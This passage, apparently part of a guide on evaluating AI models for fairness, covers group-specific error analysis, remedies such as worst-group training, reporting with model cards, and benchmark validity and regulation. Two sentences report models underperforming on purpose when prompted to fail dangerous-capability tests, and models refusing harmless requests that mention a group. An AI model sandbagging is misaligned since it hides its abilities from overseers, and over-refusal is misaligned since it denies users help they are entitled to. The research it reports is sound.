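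- *Deaths in intensive care.* White patients were 71% of the data but did not have the lowest error. Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates but very different errors, so neither group size nor the death rate explains the pattern. Among cancer patients, error ranged from 12% to 30% depending on ethnicity.
- *Book ratings.* Predictions were worse for books by women, and the curves suggested that more reviews of the less represented gender could close the gap completely.

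The predictions about unlimited data are extrapolations, and nobody collected the extra records to check them. The method also takes the labels as correct.

### Choosing a remedy

| Likely cause | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training records | More records from the group, ideally from the clinic's own patients | Records from elsewhere may make results worse |
| Too few records, and no more to be had | Reweighting or worst-group training | Neither adds information, and other groups may lose accuracy |
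| One rule for groups that differ | The group as an input, or separate or partly shared models | Small groups may have too few records |
| Unrepresentative test | A better test | It reveals the fault but doesn't repair the model |
| Wrong labels or missing inputs | New diagnoses or new measurements | Cost |
| Unknown, or too expensive to fix | Restricted use | The excluded group loses any benefit of the model |

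Worst-group training, which Rolf and colleagues tested under the name group distributionally robust optimisation, can select a different model from ordinary training. Suppose one version of the clinic's model is wrong for 10% of younger patients and 40% of older ones, and another is wrong for 15% and 30%. If 5% of the training records come from older patients, the average error rates are 11.5% and 15.75%, so ordinary training selects the first version. Worst-group training compares only each version's highest group error rate, 40% and 30%, and selects the second.

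A large neural network can nearly memorise its training records, which makes its training error low in every group, even if it performs poorly on new patients from one of them. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) found that worst-group training therefore needs strong regularisation, meaning limits on how closely the model can fit its training data.

Discarding records until all groups are the same size can work almost as well as worst-group training. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), it gave worst-group accuracy only 1.7 points lower on average and took about a seventh of the time. Every method tested needed a validation set with group labels to choose the best version of the model. Choosing by average accuracy made all of them worse, so a clinic that doesn't record age would probably gain little from any of these methods.

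The evidence from patient records is less encouraging. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared worst-group training and several alternatives with ordinary training on all the data. With few exceptions, none of these methods did better for every group examined. The researchers suggest collecting more data or reducing noise instead.

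### Remedies that make some groups worse

A remedy can close a gap by making results worse for the group that was doing well, which researchers call levelling down. If the clinic's model went from finding 95% of cases in younger patients to finding 40%, the same as in older patients, the gap would be zero but older patients would be no better off. A tester should therefore compare each group's results before and after the change, as well as the gap.

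Improving a model's results for one group can also worsen them for another. In experiments from *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* (2023), one method greatly improved results for the targeted group but made a different group the worst-performing one. On another task, reweighting corrected one bias but lowered the average score and did not correct a second bias.

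Some developers try to remove all information about the group from the model's latent representation. If they succeed, the model flags the same share of each group, which forces errors when the disease is more common in one of them. For example, if 10% of group A and 40% of group B are ill, the model's error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 30 percentage points.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tested the removal of group information on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, after widening the differences between groups in how common the outcome was. Gaps in error rates grew on four of the five tabular datasets. On one of them, the gap rose from 5 to 31 points and the AUROC fell from 90% to 71%. On the X-rays, the gaps roughly halved with little loss of AUROC, but calibration differed more between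 groups. A milder method, which removes group information only among people with the same diagnosis, usually reduced gaps in error rates with a much smaller loss of AUROC, though it too tended to worsen calibration.

### Whether remedies last

A remedy that works at one hospital may fail at another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on images from Boston, using ordinary training and five alternatives, including worst-group training. With ordinary training, miss rates for enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. On Boston images, some of the alternatives closed large gaps with little loss of AUROC.

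The researchers then tested the models on images from other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in 3 more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere were only weakly related. In a separate example, a model trained at Stanford wrongly cleared men and women about equally often there, but in Boston the rate at which it wrongly cleared patients rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

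At the new hospitals, models that held less information about patients' groups had smaller gaps on average than models chosen for the smallest gap in Boston. This seems to conflict with Parikh and colleagues, who suspect that methods for removing group information helped in earlier studies because they removed it only partly. But the X-ray results from Parikh and colleagues also showed smaller gaps in error rates, so the disagreement is mostly about tabular data and calibration. Neither study justifies removing group information without checking the result.

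A fix aimed at a known cause may transfer better. In *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025), researchers trained models to detect cancer on tissue slides from four hospitals, then retrained one to handle differences in slide preparation and scanning. The retrained model performed better at a fifth hospital that had supplied no training data. This result covers only one new hospital and overall performance, not gaps between groups.

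Medical studies rarely check whether fixes last. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies, of which 27 tested a model at a centre that had supplied no training data. Accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven studies compared groups of mothers, and five found significant gaps of more than 5 points. None had tested a fix on new patients after choosing it.

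The clinic should therefore repeat its group tests on its own patients after applying a remedy, and keep monitoring each group once the model is in use. If the model still performs poorly for older patients, the clinic can use it only for patients under 65 and have doctors assess the rest as before. This protects older patients only if the doctors have enough time and find more cases than the model does, which the clinic would also have to measure.

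## Reporting the results and judging an evaluation

If the clinic publishes only its model's accuracy of 93.9%, nobody outside the clinic can tell that the model misses most ill patients aged 65 and over. Readers need the results for each group, and enough detail to judge whether those results apply to their own patients. The table shows what the clinic could write about its first test.

| Part of the report | What the clinic could write |
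|---|---|
| Intended use | Clinic staff use the model to choose which adults get a full examination. It is not for emergencies. |
| Version and threshold | Version 1.0, which flags patients with a risk above 30% |
| Groups, and why | Under 65, and 65 and over, because normal blood values shift with age |
| Test set | 1,000 of the clinic's own past patients, none of them in the training data |
| Sensitivity, under 65 | 76 of 80 cases: 95% (95% interval 88% to 98%) |
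| Sensitivity, 65 and over | 8 of 20 cases: 40% (22% to 61%) |
| False positive rate, under 65 | 36 of 720 non-cases: 5% (4% to 7%) |
| False positive rate, 65 and over | 9 of 180 non-cases: 5% (3% to 9%) |
| Untested groups | Pregnant patients, and patients who need an interpreter |
| Known failures | The model misses most ill patients aged 65 and over, so staff should not use it to rule out the disease in them. |

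The counts are worth printing next to the percentages because a reader who sees "8 of 20" can recalculate the interval, add the results to those of another clinic, or reweight them for an older population. Without the row on untested groups, a reader could assume that the model works for pregnant patients because the report doesn't mention them.

### Model cards

Most of these items come from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with every model. A model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions that may affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The section on intended use also lists uses the model is not meant for, an idea borrowed from warning labels on food and toys.

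The quantitative analyses include results for single groups and for intersectional ones. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need for intersectional results with a failed 1976 lawsuit, in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of not hiring Black women. The judges replied that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. However, the secretaries were white, and the Black factory workers were men.

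Reports on language models need some extra entries. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that a claim of multilingual support doesn't show which languages were tested, so developers should list them. They should also publish the prompts and say whether a model that accepts images and text was tested on both.

### How often developers report results by group

Most developers of large models publish nothing about gaps between groups at release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 release reports and scored each on seven topics, from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand or repeat the evaluation). Of these reports, 121 (65%) scored 0 on differences in performance between groups, and 125 (67%) scored 0 on bias and stereotypes.

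Even the remaining third may contain little that helps a buyer. A vague sentence such as "we check for this" was enough for a score of 1. Languages also counted as groups, so a developer could score well without testing any age group or ethnicity.

Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias had declined over time. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release in the study. The decline was uneven, with the average score for bias reporting rising from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, when the study covered only 11 models. In an interview, one employee of a commercial developer said that the company played down its work on bias because of the political climate, and that evaluations often run only if they help to sell the product or regulation requires them.

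Outside researchers fill some of the gaps in developers' own reports. Their studies averaged 2.64 for detail, while the developers' reports averaged 0.77. This comparison favours the outside studies because Reuel and colleagues found those studies by searching for each topic, but scored a developer's report 0 on every topic it left out.

Readers can seldom check one source against another. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairs of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be chance, because the threshold ignores sampling error. But 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test,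 which makes it hard to find out why two scores differ. (Automatic collection may have missed some settings that the original publications contain.)

### What a good score shows

A model that does well for every group on several benchmarks is less likely to fail badly on similar cases. Any stronger conclusion depends on the benchmarks. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 110 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings. They deliberately chose papers that criticise benchmarks, so the review is useful for identifying possible problems but is a poor guide to how common they are.

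**Construct validity** is the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. One study in the review found that four popular tests of stereotyping in language models did not specify what they meant by terms such as "stereotype". A better score on such a test may not mean less stereotyping. Another study found that most clinical benchmarks did not match what doctors said they needed from AI.

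Validity can also differ between groups. A quiz in formal Hindi may show how well the clinic's chatbot serves patients who write formal Hindi, but it is a poorer test for patients who mix Hindi with English. Format also matters, because many bias tests are multiple choice and a model's choices don't necessarily predict what it will write in open-ended answers.

**Leaked test items** make a model look better than it is, because it may have memorised the answers. In 2023, researchers gave GPT-4 easy programming problems from a competition website. It regularly solved those published before 5 September 2021 and none of those published later. Comparing scores on questions written before and after the training data end still works for newer models. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which only 9 of 30 models came with any report on overlap between training and test data.

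Leaked test questions can distort gaps between groups as well as overall scores. Suppose a chatbot can answer 75% of unseen questions in both English and Hindi, but has memorised 20% of the English test. It will score 20% + 0.8 × 75% = 80% in English and 75% in Hindi, a five-point gap even though it is equally able in both languages. If it were weaker in Hindi and the Hindi questions had leaked instead, the leak could hide a real gap.

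**Optimising for the test** can raise a score without helping anyone. Counting vulgar words, for example, is a reasonable way to look for abusive output, but training a model to minimise that count may also stop it from using words that a group has reclaimed. Scores can also be deliberately lowered. In a 2024 experiment, researchers prompted leading models to fail tests of dangerous abilities while doing as well as before on harmless ones. A buyer can reduce these risks by keeping some test cases private and replacing them regularly.

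**Benchmarks can give conflicting results** because they measure different things. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) measured how strongly cues about a person's religion, race or gender changed the responses of eleven language models. One model's responses changed a lot with religion (0.263 on the audit's scale) and race (0.193) but little with gender (0.043). A test of gender bias alone would have made it look much fairer than a test of religious bias.

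*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a similar problem in safety tests. Models often protected prominent racial and religious groups better than disabled people. The models also refused some harmless requests merely because they mentioned a group. A tester who counts only refusals of harmful requests would see good protection but miss the refusals of harmless ones.

### Benchmark suites or leaderboards

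A leaderboard ranks models by one score. In *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024) argue that researchers should replace fairness leaderboards with suites of benchmarks, which report several measurements side by side without averaging them.

They mainly argue that fairness goals conflict and that the right balance depends on the use. Some blind people want image captions to mention a person's apparent gender because it helps them understand the social situation, but some transgender and non-binary people object to software guessing it. The figures below are invented.

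| Captioning model | Score for stating gender correctly | Score for not guessing gender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Model 2 | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 50 | 55 |

A leaderboard would rank model 3 first, though model 1 is better for the first purpose and model 2 for the second. Someone who sees both columns can choose the model that suits their purpose. They may also find a way to avoid the conflict, for instance by asking the people in a photo how they want to be described.

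Wang and colleagues say that existing suites fall short of this. Researchers often assemble them from whatever tests are convenient, and few researchers record which harms their suites leave out. Most benchmarks also settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. If most annotators find a joke harmless but most annotators from the group it targets do not, the benchmark will label it "harmless". A suite could instead report a separate score for each view.

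Buyers and regulators have to make choices, and few have time to study 30 scores. Wang and colleagues concede that leaderboards provide a shared measure that is easy to understand. All the policy specialists interviewed for *Evaluation Cards* said that people in their field need clear takeaways. *Evaluation Cards* therefore offers two views of the same record. The technical view lists settings and differences between sources, and the summary explains in plain language what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and who it is for.

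The two positions are closer than they sound, because Wang and colleagues accept a specialised leaderboard if the application is well understood and the leaderboard's makers say which values they put first. The clinic could reject any screening model that finds fewer than 80% of cases in any group, then rank the rest by the total number of cases found at the same false positive rate. Buyers would get a simple list, and no model could reach the top by doing well only for the largest group. General-purpose models are harder to rank this way because nobody knows all their uses in advance.

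### Leaderboards that users weight themselves

Another option is to let users decide which kinds of question matter most to them. Jung and colleagues built a tool for this from the LMArena votes they had analysed. Users choose kinds of question, give some of them double weight, and see how the ranking changes. They can also read the questions and answers behind any score.

The ranking can change a lot from one category to another. The ranking for "data processing and analysis" had a correlation of only 0.60 with the overall ranking, compared with over 0.93 for a few other categories. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

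Ten people, most of whom worked with AI, tried the tool and generally used it sensibly. One ignored a model's 100% win rate in a category because it was based on few votes, and another removed advanced topics when choosing a model to tutor school pupils. Ten people are too few to show that such tools lead to better choices, and the study didn't check whether the models the participants picked later worked well.

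A company that sets its own weights could adjust them until its preferred model wins, so it should fix and publish them before looking at the ranking. Weighting also can't correct errors in the underlying votes. When two AI graders judged one answer to a maths question right and the other wrong, voters picked the right one only 74% of the time. And if a tool lets users weight topics but not groups of people, a hospital can't use it to find out how well a model serves older patients.

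### When identical treatment is the wrong goal

Many fairness tests change a person's group in a question and count any change in the answer as bias. In a 2025 paper, *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Angelina Wang and colleagues object that this rewards models for ignoring differences that matter. They present tests of whether models distinguish between groups when they should.

Suppose, for example, that the clinic tests its chatbot with 100 questions, each written in two versions, one from a man and one from a woman. The two versions should get the same answer for 80 of the questions, such as how to treat a burn, and different answers for the other 20, such as which cancer screening to book.

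| | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer where it should be the same (80 questions) | 80 | 75 |
| Different answer where it should differ (20 questions) | 0 | 20 |
| Score on a test that rewards identical answers | 100% | 75% |
| Questions handled appropriately | 80% | 95% |

The usual test prefers chatbot 1, which gives either men or women the wrong screening advice. The remedy is to decide beforehand which answers should differ and to report the first two rows separately. (A different answer can still be a wrong one, so someone also has to check the content.)

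Tests of identical treatment are still appropriate when the group is irrelevant, as when two patients describe the same symptoms in different dialects. The difficult cases are those in which people disagree about whether the group should matter. For example, a scholarship committee may want a model that considers race or one that ignores it, depending on the scholarship's purpose and the law. A benchmark can show whether a model considers race, but the committee has to decide whether it should.

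### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed rules, which apply to high-risk systems, including many hiring tools and medical devices. Developers must use training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for. They must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. Where appropriate, a system's instructions must include its performance for specific groups.

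The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must protect the sensitive data and delete them afterwards.

Under the 2024 text, these duties were to apply from August 2026 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. It also proposed letting more developers use sensitive data to check for bias. Guides written before the proposal may give the wrong dates, so anyone planning a test to comply with the Act should work from the current consolidated text.

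General-purpose models are less clearly covered. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that AI rules are less specific about fairness than about safety and security. They would require model suppliers to disclose whom they supply, and companies that build products on those models to test them where people use them. This division makes sense for the clinic's chatbot, because its maker can't know which languages the clinic's patients speak.

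The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers report performance for relevant groups, such as those defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and suggests a model card as one format. FDA guidance describes what the agency expects but generally does not bind companies, even in final form.

Technical standards are mostly voluntary too. In a 2022 publication on AI bias, NIST sorts the causes of bias into systemic, statistical and human. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, it asks organisations to evaluate fairness and document the results. In July 2025 the White House called for the framework to be revised to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, so users should check which version a supplier has followed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a 2021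 report on sources and measures of bias (ISO/IEC TR 24027) and a 2024 specification on treating bias in classification and regression models (ISO/IEC TS 12791).

None of these documents sets a single maximum gap between groups for all systems. A supplier that claims to comply with them may have tested its system carefully and still found a large gap, so a buyer should ask to see the test results.

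### Questions to ask about an evaluation

- Did the testers evaluate the same version, at the same threshold or with the same prompts, that people will use?
- Whom does the test set describe, and how do they differ from the people the model will serve?
- Who chose the groups, and did they choose them before seeing the results?
- How many cases, and not just people, does each group have, and how wide are the intervals?
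- Which errors does the main score count, and whom do those errors hurt?
- Are the labels, or the AI grader, about equally reliable in every group?
- Could the model have trained on the test, or its developers have tuned it to the test?
- If the test rewards identical treatment, should the answers really be identical?
- Which groups did nobody test?
- Has anyone other than the developer repeated the evaluation, and did they get the same result?
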